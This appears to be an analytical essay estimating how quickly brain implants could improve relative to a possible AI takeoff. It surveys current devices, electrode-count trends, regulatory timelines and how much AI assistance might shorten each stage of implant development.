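In the fastest case in the growth models, software improves 32 times as fast as before, which gives a takeoff of 4.5 months with the chips held fixed. No progress measured so far is close to that speed. Anthropic's implied speed-up is about 3 times, and it would have to grow more than tenfold to match.

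But companies reached the present pace with people still doing part of the research, and takeoff begins only when AI is about as able as those people. The table therefore gives a plausible pace for the start of a takeoff. If the pace were 2 in the first year and 4 in the second, six years of progress would take two years, instead of the three it would take at a constant pace of 2. The pace at the start of takeoff would be lower than today's only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's help, chips became scarcer, or people chose to slow down.

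## Estimating how fast brain implants improve today

At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, AI would go from human-level to far superhuman in roughly two to five years if companies kept buying chips. Estimating how much implants could improve in that time requires knowing their generation time, the time from one usable device to the next. No company has yet sold two successive implants, so the estimate has to come from partial evidence about what today's devices do, how fast recording has improved, and how long each stage of development takes.

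### What implants can do at the end of 2026

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, at age 45, he joined a long-running academic trial called BrainGate2 at the University of California, Davis. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech, and a decoder turns their signals into text when he tries to talk. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words, averaging 56 a minute.

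In tests, the decoder also got more than 99% of his words right when he voiced them, but at 31 words a minute rather than at that speed. When he only mouthed them, which tired him less, it got 96.5% right at 50 words a minute. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct.

A skilled typist produces 10 bits per second. Calculated the same way, 56 words a minute is 4.7 bits per second. His cursor control reached 2.9 bits per second, about half the rate of people using a mouse. The implant let him work again, but a healthy person who used it instead of a keyboard and mouse would work more slowly.

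Neuralink's implant is a disc about the size of a coin, with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads that a robot inserts into the cortex. The company had 21 trial participants in January 2026 (Santhosh, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*) and more than 30 by late November (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In 2024 Neuralink said that its first user, Noland Arbaugh, had selected squares on a grid at 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Because this was the company's own test, the 8 bits per second isn't directly comparable with the 2.9 from Davis.

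Paradromics is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, surgeons in Michigan gave a woman in her sixties the first long-term Connexus, an implant with 421 electrodes. Paradromics announced that by September she could choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone, but it gave no speaking rate. She has to stay near a cart of electronics that plugs into the wall, according to Nexithon Technologies' *A Brain Implant's Hardest Deadline Is 10 Milliseconds* (2026).

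Paradromics' *Platform* also advertises a rate above 200 bits per second, which would be more than 40 times the Davis result. In the company's benchmark, researchers played tones to sheep and decoded from the animals' brains which tones they had heard. This shows how much the electrodes can pick up, but it doesn't measure how fast someone could use them to send a message.

Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, is implanted through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. The vessel wall blurs the signal, so users can give simple commands but can't produce fluent speech. Ten people received the first version, and one has used it for more than five years. On 12 November 2026, Synchron paused patient enrollment for its second version because of a problem with the lead, the wire between the electrodes and the electronics, according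 to 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). The company said it had found no danger to patients and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not asked for the pause.

Precision Neuroscience's implant is a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain. In 2025 the FDA cleared it for up to 30 days of use. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) notes that recent reports on surface arrays of that size cover only short use during operations.

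China now has the most people with brain implants. About 120 patients there have had an implant for more than a month and still have it, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). In March 2026, China's regulator approved a Neuracle (博睿康) device that 科技区角 calls the first invasive interface approved for sale anywhere. The device reads brain signals and drives an air-powered glove so that people with spinal injuries in the neck can grasp objects.

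| Device | Where the electrodes sit | Electrodes | People | Reported ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis speech implant | In the cortex | 256 | 1 | 56 words a minute; cursor at 2.9 bits per second |
| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | Cursor at 8 bits per second (company's test) |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex | 421 | First long-term user in June 2026 | Free speech, with no published rate |
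| Synchron Stentrode, first version | In a vein | 16 | 10 | Simple commands |
| Precision's film | On the cortex | 1,024 | Short-term patients only | No long-term results |
| Neuracle's device | Outside the brain's outer membrane | 8 | Trial patients and 12 prescriptions | Grasping with a powered glove |

The number of people in brain implant trials has grown much faster than the ability of any one device. A survey cited by Xing and colleagues found only 67 people in long-term trials worldwide between 1998 and 2023. More users help designers find problems sooner, but don't by themselves make the next device better.

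### How long implants last and what goes wrong

An electrode can stop working long before the implant does. In Neuralink's first patient, Arbaugh, 80–85% of the electrodes failed, and in the second only about 400 of the 1,024 gave signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Those figures date from 2024 and may not describe later patients, but they show that the electrode count on a product page can overstate how many electrodes record signals. Arbaugh could still play video games with his remaining electrodes, so usefulness doesn't fall in proportion to the number of electrodes lost.

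Some implants have lasted many years. A Dutch woman with ALS used hers at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control became unreliable and she stopped using it after seven and a half years, although engineers found no technical fault. Implants in BrainGate's first 14 participants stayed in place for an average of 872 days. Neuralink's oldest implant has been in place for less than three years, so nobody knows how long that design lasts in people. Paradromics reports that electrodes like those in Connexus made stable recordings in two sheep for more than four years.

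BrainGate has the longest safety record. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* covers 12,203 days of implantation between 2004 and 2021, with 68 device-related problems. Six were serious, or one for every five and a half years of implantation. About half of the 68 involved skin irritation or similar changes around the wound or the connector that passes through the scalp. Wireless implants have no such connector and should avoid many of these. No participant had an infection inside the skull that required removing the implant.

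Surface electrodes carry different risks. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives an infection rate of 1–3% and a symptomatic bleeding rate of 0–4%, depending on the surgical centre and how long the electrodes stay in. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept these risks.

### What implants can write to the brain

All the devices in the table read neural signals. Writing signals into the brain itself is further behind, but writing to the nerves that lead to it is not. About a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve of the inner ear. Many recipients can follow speech, so the cochlear implant is probably the highest-bandwidth writing device in general use. It works because the brain can already interpret signals from that nerve.

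The eye offers a similar shortcut. PRIMA, made by the company Science Corp, sits under the retina and works with special glasses to stimulate surviving cells. Europe cleared it for sale in July 2026, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*. The company's three-year results cover only 18 of the 38 people who received the implant, as BCI, Decoded (2026) points out in *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts*. Of those 18, 14 could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart. The success rate among all 38 was 37% if none of the other 20 reached that mark, and 89% if all of them did.

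Stimulating the brain can produce simple sensations. Xing and colleagues describe five people who had electrodes in the brain area that handles touch for between two and ten years. Across 170 million pulses, researchers recorded 53 cases in which a sensation continued after the stimulation ended. Most lasted under ten seconds and none was painful. The current needed to produce a sensation rose slightly each year, but the person who had the implant for ten years could still feel touch through it.

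Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see spots of light called phosphenes. Neuralink's Blindsight would use a camera to choose which spots to produce, and Neurotech Reports describes a 1,680-channel stimulation chip for it. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first human implant was coming soon. A pattern of dots could help a blind person find a doorway, but it would be a very poor way to deliver ideas to someone who can read a screen.

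No implant has been shown to improve a healthy person's thinking. The nearest evidence is a 2018 study in which researchers in the United States stimulated the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about a third. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a weakness, and it might not raise a healthy person's score. The neurologist Phil Kennedy had electrodes placed in his own healthy brain in 2014, but he did it to record his speech signals, not to improve his thinking. He temporarily lost the ability to speak after the operation.

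Step 5 of the estimate can therefore extrapolate from past progress in reading from the brain, but it has no starting value for writing to a merged human's brain, because no existing device puts a belief or memory chosen by the AI into anyone's head.

### How long until a million neurons

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed decades of experiments and found that the largest number of neurons (nerve cells) recorded at once had doubled about every seven years, according to *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026). Stevenson has kept adding new experiments to the survey, and Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about seven years.

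xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) suggests a faster trend, with a doubling time of perhaps 3.5 years for electrodes and two years for imaging, which uses a microscope to record cells that glow when they are active. According to an update to that post, Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got a longer doubling time. A few record-breaking experiments can skew the most recent part of such a trend, so 3.5 years is a reasonable fast case and seven years a reasonable middle one.

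A common target for brain implants is to communicate with a million neurons, about one in 100,000 of those in the brain. In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA announced a programme to build an implant that could communicate with up to that many, and Paradromics became one of its contractors. A decade later, the company's Connexus implant has 421 electrodes.

The time needed is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

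years = D × log₂(1,000,000 / N)

D is the doubling time in years, and N is the number of neurons that today's device records. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, so it records about 1,024 neurons if each electrode picks up one on average, which is a fair assumption. Recording a million neurons would take a 977-fold increase, or 9.9 doublings, which is about 70 years at seven years per doubling.

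| Starting point | Neurons | Doublings needed | Years if D is 7 | Years if D is 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis speech implant | 256 | 11.9 | 84 | 42 |
| Neuralink's second patient, working electrodes only | 400 | 11.3 | 79 | 40 |
| Neuralink, all electrodes | 1,024 | 9.9 | 70 | 35 |
| A hypothetical future implant | 10,000 | 6.6 | 47 | 23 |

The starting electrode count affects the projected date less than the doubling time does. Counting all of Neuralink's electrodes instead of only the working ones brings the date forward by about nine years in the slow case, while halving the doubling time brings it forward by 35 or more.

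The two-year figure for imaging doesn't belong in this formula, because the method isn't close to being a product for people. Researchers have used it to record about a million neurons at once in mice, but the mice carried an added gene that made their cells glow and had a window in the skull so the microscope could see them.

The trend also describes laboratory records, mostly in animals, so implants for people need a separate estimate. With only two data points, that estimate depends heavily on which devices are compared. BrainGate's first participant had 96 electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's first had 1,024 in 2024, which is one doubling every 5.9 years. Replacing the Neuralink figure with the Davis man's 256 electrodes in 2023 gives a doubling time of 13 years.

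Neither trend is guaranteed to continue. Neuralink went far beyond BrainGate's electrode count in a single design because it had money and used manufacturing methods from the chip industry. A richer company could make a similar jump. But more electrodes also mean more wires, more damage during insertion and more heat, so being able to manufacture ten times as many does not yet mean that a brain can hold them.

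### From first design to general use

A new implant goes through a fairly standard series of stages. Engineers design it and test it in animals, then ask a regulator for permission to try it in a few people. If that goes well, the company runs a pivotal trial, a larger study meant to provide evidence for approval. After approval, hospitals must train surgeons and insurers must agree to pay.

Neuralink and Paradromics show how long these stages have taken in the United States.

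| Stage | Neuralink N1 | Paradromics Connexus |
|---|---|---|
| Company founded and design begins | 2016 | 2015 |
| First request for a human trial | Early 2022, refused | Not public |
| FDA permits a first trial | May 2023 | November 2025 |
| First long-term implant | January 2024 | June 2026 |
| FDA permits a pivotal trial | November 2026 | Not yet |
| Possible approval for sale | Late 2029 to late 2030 | No basis for a date |

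The last date for Neuralink is an estimate. Neuralink plans to follow patients in its pivotal trial, LINK, for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If recruitment and the FDA's review each take six to twelve months, the whole process will take three to four years. It could be quicker if the FDA accepted earlier results. On these dates, Neuralink would have taken about eight years from its founding to its first patient and another six or seven to reach the market.

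Neuralink spent longer on design and animal work than on getting regulatory approval for human trials. The company was six years old when it applied to the FDA, whose initial refusal delayed approval by a little over a year. RTTNews' *Elon Musk's Neuralink Gets FDA Approval For Human Trials* lists the agency's concerns as the lithium battery, the chance that the implant's tiny wires would move to other parts of the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue.

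Companies' own forecasts are a poor source for these dates. Musk had predicted since 2019 that human trials would start soon, according to Medical Brief's *FDA green-lights Musk’s brain implant for human study*, and they started in 2024. In June 2026, Synchron had $200 million of new funding and was preparing a pivotal trial for that year, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Five months later, Synchron stopped enrolling patients because of the faulty lead.

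Neuracle's device is the main evidence for a shorter path. The first patient received it in October 2023, and China approved it in March 2026, two years and five months later. Its eight electrodes lie outside the membrane that covers the brain, so the surgery is less dangerous and Neuracle had less to prove. A simple device can evidently be approved quickly, but a merged human would need a complicated one. Approval also didn't bring wide use at once, as doctors had written only 12 prescriptions by mid-November.

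These figures measure how long one device takes. The interval between devices can be shorter, because a company can start designing the next one while the current one is in trials. But this overlap only helps if the designers don't have to wait for the trial results. A lead that weakens after three years in the body won't show up in the first year of a trial, and by the time it does, the next design may already contain the same lead.

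Synchron is the only one of these companies with a documented second version in human trials. It implanted its first patient in 2019 and was enrolling people for the new version in 2026. The interval is about seven years, and the pause is now lengthening it.

Seven years is therefore a sensible middle estimate for how long a hardware generation takes at today's speed. A good low estimate is four years, which assumes a year and a half to modify an existing design, followed by Neuracle's two and a half years of trials and review. The high estimate is 13 years, which is the time from Neuralink's founding to the earliest likely sale of its implant, and assumes no overlap between generations.

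### Why an implanted person can't simply upgrade

Software is the exception. The Davis team replaced the man's decoder several times while he was using it, without changing the electrodes. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that an early version got 90% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000 on the second day of use. The newest version got 99%. Improvements like these can reach an implanted person overnight, as long as the electrodes already pick up the information the better decoder needs.

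New electrodes require another operation. Over months, the body surrounds a device in the brain with scar tissue, and removing the device can tear the attached tissue. A new device may not record well from the scarred spot, so surgeons may have to use a different spot. The person then has to heal and train a new decoder. In sheep, the lining of the vein grew over the mesh of Synchron's device. This growth helps hold the device in place but would also make it hard to remove.

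Surgeons have removed brain implants, but Xing and colleagues describe the available data on removed devices as limited. Their review cites a study of ten electrode arrays taken from three people after roughly two and a half to six years. The coatings, insulation and tips had deteriorated, although damage didn't always match a loss of electrical performance. The review lists upgrades among the reasons for further surgery, along with infection and hardware failure. In 2020 Neuralink showed a healthy pig whose implant had been removed, which is evidence that removal is survivable but not that it leaves thinking unchanged, since a pig can't report subtle changes.

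Surgeons replace the batteries in deep brain stimulators, which treat Parkinson's disease, every few years and leave the electrodes in place. A brain-computer interface could similarly have a replaceable electronics unit. Users could then get faster chips and better radios, but the number and position of their electrodes would stay fixed.

The risks of repeated operations also add up. If each operation had a 3% chance of causing a serious infection or bleed, a person who had five would face a 14% chance of at least one. Many people would skip generations of implants. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh knew when he volunteered that he would get the worst implant Neuralink would ever make. People who expect implants to improve quickly have a good reason to wait, and that reason would get stronger if implants did start to improve every year.

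So the average merged human would lag behind the newest device. If a new implant appeared every seven years and people upgraded each time, their hardware would average three and a half years old. If they skipped every second generation, it would average seven. AI has no such lag, since a company can move all its users to a new model in a day.

### Choices that change the estimate

Brain implants have improved much faster when measured in useful bits than in electrodes. In Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, the fastest participant had 192 electrodes and typed 39 characters a minute, about eight words, by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard. Nine years later the Davis man produced 56 words a minute with 256 electrodes. Words per minute rose sevenfold, doubling about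 every 3.3 years, while the number of electrodes rose by a third.

Most of that gain came from a one-time switch from pointing at letters to decoding attempted speech. A team at Stanford reached 62 words a minute in 2023, although its decoder got about one word in four wrong. Since then accuracy has improved, but speed hasn't. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the rate can double only once or twice more before it is limited by how fast a person can speak. Useful bits are the right thing to count, but they can't keep growing for decades as the number of electrodes can.

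A skilled typist produces 10 bits per second, and the Davis implant reaches 4.7. Matching the typist would take 1.1 more doublings, so at 3.3 years per doubling, the first patient could reach that speed in about four years. Neuralink's path from first patient to market takes about six years, so patients in general might get such a device in ten years. If regulators then asked for separate trials in healthy volunteers, lasting another seven years, healthy people would wait 17 years in total.

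| What the estimator counts | Years from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Useful bits, first patient | 4 |
| Useful bits, on sale to patients | 10 |
| Useful bits, on sale to healthy people after separate trials | 17 |
| Electrodes, first patient, if the task needed 10,000 of them and D is 7 | 23 |

All four rows are defensible answers to what sounds like one question. A forecast in years is hard to use unless the forecaster also specifies who will have the device and what that person will be able to do with it.

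The 17 years are the least certain, because nobody has run a trial in healthy people. Current trials admit only people with severe disabilities. Regulators weigh risk against benefit, and healthy volunteers can already do what these implants restore, such as talking to their families. At BrainGate's rate, 10,000 healthy users would have about 1,800 serious device-related problems a year. Wireless devices should cause fewer problems, and healthy people should recover from surgery more easily than people with ALS. But an implant that only matches a good typist's speed would offer them almost no benefit to justify even a much smaller risk. Trials in healthy people will probably have to wait for a device that does something their hands and eyes can't, and we can't predict when that will happen from the trends in electrodes and words per minute.

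## Estimating how far AI could shorten implant development

Developing a new generation of brain implants takes about seven years today. AI could shorten some stages much more than others, since it can compare a thousand designs overnight but wounds would still need time to heal. The estimate therefore has to divide the seven years into stages and work out separately how much AI could shorten each one.

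### Thinking, parallel work and waiting

Some of implant development is mostly thinking, such as deciding where the electrodes go, writing the decoder and working out why a lead broke. AI can take over much of this and do it faster, although someone still has to make the prototypes.

Other work goes faster when more people do it at once. Three laboratories can implant devices in three times as many sheep as one, and three hospitals can find patients sooner. After the FDA allowed the first Connexus trial, teams at three American centres began screening people for it, according to Paradromics' *Clinical Study*. Neuralink has trials in the United States, Canada and Britain. The British trial has two sites and can take up to seven participants, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. It may also become easier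 to perform more operations. Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants* reports that Musk planned mass production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026.

The remaining time is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond, and some of these waits are short. Neuralink's second participant went home the day after surgery, according to Phoenix Bioscience Core's *PRIME Study Progress Update*. The first British patient controlled a computer within hours. Another participant exceeded 10 bits per second in cursor control in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Regaining movement takes longer. *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog* (Toohey, 2026) describes Keith Thomas, who broke his neck in 2020 and now has implants that bypass the injury. His arm strength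 rose 86% over 35 weeks.

Late harm and wear take the longest to detect. Hahn (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, reports that most of the electrode arrays in 14 people kept picking up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. That finding required at least 7.3 years of observation. Studying more animals or patients would not shorten the wait. Watching 200 sheep for one year, instead of two for more than four years as Paradromics did, would reveal rarer faults but miss any that begin in the fourth year.

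### A timetable for one generation

The table divides up seven years for a company that already has one implant and is developing the next. Only two of today's figures come from sources. Seven months is the time between the FDA's permission for the Connexus trial and the first operation, and 24 months is the follow-up that Neuralink plans for its pivotal trial. All the other figures, including every AI-assisted one, are assumptions, and those for today were chosen so that the total matches the middle estimate of seven years.

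| Stage | Kind of work | Months today | Cautious, with AI | Optimistic, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, prototypes and decoder | Mostly thinking | 12 (assumed) | 4 | 1 |
| Animal studies | Mostly parallel | 12 (assumed) | 9 | 6 |
| Permission for a first trial | Mostly thinking | 3 (assumed) | 3 | 1 |
| Finding the first participant and operating | Parallel | 7 (sourced) | 5 | 2 |
| Small first trial: healing, scarring, learning, early harm | Waiting | 12 (assumed) | 12 | 6 |
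| Recruiting for the pivotal trial | Parallel | 6 (assumed) | 4 | 1 |
| Watching for late harm | Waiting | 24 (sourced) | 24 | 12 |
| Final analysis and approval | Mostly thinking | 8 (assumed) | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 84 | 66 | 30 |

With AI, a generation of implants therefore takes 5.5 years in the cautious case and 2.5 years in the optimistic one, speed-ups of 1.3 and 2.8 times.

Even the largest gains in thinking speed shorten the total time surprisingly little. If AI did all the design, analysis and paperwork instantly, it would save 23 months and leave 61, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If the parallel work took no time either, the 36 months of waiting would remain, and the speed-up would be 2.3 times. This is Amdahl's law again, with the body as the slow component. In the optimistic case, AI makes design twelve times as fast, but that change alone shortens the generation by just 13%, so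 applying the design speed-up to the whole generation is a mistake, though a common one.

The optimistic total is below 36 months because it also assumes that the waiting time is halved. That would be reasonable if late faults had early signs, such as a slight change in an electrode's resistance during the first year, and AI learned to recognise them. Engineers can already age some coatings faster by soaking them in hot salt water, but they have no equivalent method for a living brain.

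The waiting could also be longer than the table shows. In KQED's *Elon Musk's latest startup wants to test brain-reading sensors in paralyzed patients*, Ryan Stellar, who worked on software for regulatory applications, guessed that Neuralink would need a trial of 100 to 1,000 people. He thought the company would have to observe them for at least two years, and perhaps seven. Seven years of follow-up would raise the cautious total from five and a half years to ten and a half.

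A company could shorten the loop further by overlapping the generations, but it would not learn about faults that appear late in time for the next design. If it began that design at the end of the small first trial, the loop would take 46 months today, 33 in the cautious case and 16 in the optimistic one.

### What a century of progress in a decade would mean

General forecasts of AI-driven science include much larger speed-ups. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. His definition of powerful AI includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

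He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks better researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

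Amodei also lists five limits on intelligence, all of which apply to implants: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of the system, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics. Complexity matters most for devices that write to the brain. Philip Sabes, one of Neuralink's founding scientists, told a Shanghai meeting in September 2026 that the main obstacle to treating people with brain stimulation is that doctors can't predict its effects. He called current practice "poke and hope" (Inside BCI, *Arbor Neuroscience CEO Philip Sabes tells Shanghai BCI symposium*, 2026).

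Amodei's factor of ten does not justify cutting the generation time from seven years to about eight months, a third of the planned follow-up in Neuralink's trial. The factor describes how many discoveries biologists make in a year, and they can work on many independent ones at the same time, but each generation of a device has to follow the last. Amodei recognises this difference. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times and each takes a certain amount of time.

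He suggests that developing a drug could take about a year from start to finish, and a few attempts. If a new implant also took a year, its development would be faster than any in the table. Applying the drug estimate to implants is optimistic, because a patient can stop taking a drug but needs surgery to remove a faulty electrode.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the broader forecast that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort available from AI has been growing more than 500 times as fast. They calculate that total effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Their conservative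 scenario, in which training runs can't get bigger, still gives a ten-million-fold rise.

Their forecast of a century of progress in a decade is an average over all technology. If nine fields out of ten each made 110 years of progress in a decade and the tenth made its usual ten, the average would be 100. They say this century of progress is possible with no progress at all in medicine, and they give human drug trials as an example of something hard to speed up. Someone could therefore accept their forecast and still expect implants to improve at today's pace.

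They do give reasons why slow fields might speed up too. Researchers with abundant AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of work choosing the most informative experiments, and could learn more from old data. Simulations could replace some experiments. For implants, these methods should reduce the number of failed generations more than the length of each one. If AI got a design right on the second attempt instead of the fourth, it would save two generations, or eleven years at the cautious pace. That may be the largest saving, but a table of stages doesn't show it.

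A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects to Amodei's forecast because he seems to imagine AI staying only a little smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects a smaller effect than people might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If AI instead becomes far superhuman within two to five years, as the pace at Anthropic suggests, the takeoff could end while his compressed century is still under way. Biological research might then advance faster than he predicted, but too late to help people keep up during the takeoff.

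In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei kept his earlier definition of powerful AI. He wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further off, and imagined 50 million such minds appearing around 2027. If powerful AI arrives earlier, the whole compressed century starts earlier, but implant makers don't get more time during the takeoff.

### Neuralink's 50,000-hour decoder

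Neuralink has provided the best example so far of AI speeding up one part of this work. The signals from an implant drift as electrodes shift and the brain changes, so a decoder that worked on Monday may misread the same intention by Friday. Users then have to recalibrate it by showing the computer again what they mean. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Neuralink's participants spent about 55 minutes a week on this, usually in daily sessions of around ten minutes.

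In early October 2026 the company announced that it had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. Most of the recordings had no labels showing what the person was trying to do, so the model looked for stable patterns in thousands of hours from each participant and passed a steadier version of the signal to the decoder (Antipov 2026, *Рекорд мозга*). Language models learn from unlabelled text in a similar way.

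Some decoders then stayed accurate for more than three weeks instead of a few days. Some participants needed only ten minutes of calibration a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration. Neuralink also tried a cursor that jumps to the predicted target. One participant set a company record of 11.32 bits per second, 9% above the old one of 10.39. The record comes from the company's own test, but it is slightly above what Neuralink's engineers managed with a mouse. This suggests that the implant can now match healthy hands at pointing, though it doesn't help users decide where to point.

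This progress belongs mainly in the table's first row, because Neuralink improved only the decoder. A person who uses the implant for 50 hours a week saves about 45 minutes, or 1.5% of that time, though she may value being free of a daily chore much more than the time saved. The operation, the scarring and the two-year follow-up take as long as before.

Collecting the data took more than two years. It should go faster now because many people can record at once. Thirty people who each used an implant for ten hours a day would produce another 50,000 hours in less than six months. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reports that Neuralink plans to combine data from different people and eventually do without calibration. So far, though, models trained on several people's data have not improved live use, so a new participant can't simply start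 with a model trained on others. A device with electrodes in a different part of the brain might need entirely new recordings.

Academic work gives some reason to expect progress on this. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans. It helped with eight decoding tasks, but a model trained from scratch did just as well once researchers had more than about 90 minutes of data for a new task. *NeuroLens* (Zhang, 2026) reports a model that adapts to unfamiliar nerve cells after only a few examples. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay from MIT, predicts that this kind of training will cut calibration for new patients from hours to minutes. Saving those hours would be very useful in a clinic but would barely shorten a generation time of several years.

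Precision Neuroscience has combined more than 180 hours of recordings from 70 patients at twelve medical centres into one map of the human nervous system. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) reports that co-founder Benjamin Rapoport argues an interface with the whole brain is "more fundamentally, a data milestone" than a hardware one. If he is right, many short recordings made in parallel could replace some of the slow progress towards a million electrodes. However, no number of short recordings can show how a device behaves after five years in one person, and each person would still need electrodes to carry their thoughts even if the map were perfect.

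### Whether brain research would help AI more

Even if faster brain research succeeds, it might not help people keep up with AI, because AI builders may be able to use it first. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this worry only as a question in a footnote on If Anyone Builds It.

Suppose neuroscientists discover roughly how the brain stores a new fact without disturbing old ones. An AI laboratory can try the idea in a small network that week, and an inexact copy is good enough if the network learns better. An implant maker who wants to write a fact into a person's memory has to know exactly how that person's brain stores it, and then complete animal studies and clinical trials. The same discovery could therefore speed up AI years before it improves an implant.

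How much this matters depends on the time each side saves. If a discovery saved implant makers one year and shortened the takeoff from three years to two and a half, people would still be six months better off. If it shortened the takeoff to one year, they would be a year worse off.

Neuroscience helped AI in the past, but the recent record gives the objection much less support. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as simplified models of nerve cells, and the networks that transformed image recognition in the 2010s had a layout inspired by studies of vision in cats. The transformer, however, came out of work on machine translation and required no new discovery about the brain. Neither did the additional compute, additional data and better training methods behind most of the progress since then.

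Ideas now seem to flow mostly the other way, from AI to brain implants. Zhang took the design of NeuroLens from a family of AI models that learn by predicting missing or future content. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* describes a system that connects a brain decoder to language models trained on audio. The decoder set records on two standard tests of turning brain signals into text. Even in 2016, when a paralysed monkey took its first steps with a stimulator that sent its brain signals to its legs, the result depended more on machine learning than on better electrodes, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*.

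A plan by Synchron and the chipmaker Nvidia comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model* reports that the companies want to train a model directly on brain activity, which Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, described as "abstracting human cognition at its source". But the stated purpose is to improve features for Synchron's users. The Stentrode also records from beside the motor cortex, so its signals are much more likely to reveal a wish to move than how a brain stores beliefs.

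This record is reassuring about today's research, but it can't rule out a future problem, because nobody has yet made the kind of discovery that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. People learn from far less data than AI does, and a discovery that explained how could be extremely valuable to an AI company. The risk is probably low for research into better electrodes and movement decoders, and higher for research into memory and reasoning, which a merged human would need.

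### Ways around the waiting

Supporters of augmentation can reply that the timetable assumes developers will keep making the same kind of device. A far more capable AI might find a way to connect with the brain without open surgery, which would remove most of the waiting. A company could revise a headset every year, and its users could upgrade without risking infection.

Early versions of this exist. Meta trained Brain2Qwerty v2 on about 22,000 sentences that nine volunteers typed while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields from outside the head. Another team collected about 10,000 hours of recordings without surgery from thousands of people in six months, according to nee1r's *Research Team Collects 10,000 Hours of Neuro-Language Data*. That is roughly the average rate at which Neuralink gathered its 50,000 hours.

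Meta's volunteers were typing, however, which was already a faster way to enter the text. The skull also blurs signals, and a system that only reads brain activity can't put an answer into someone's memory. AI may find a method that overcomes both problems, but current trends give no basis for predicting when. An estimator should treat such a method as a separate scenario, with its own probability and a generation time of perhaps a year, rather than average it into the figures for implants.

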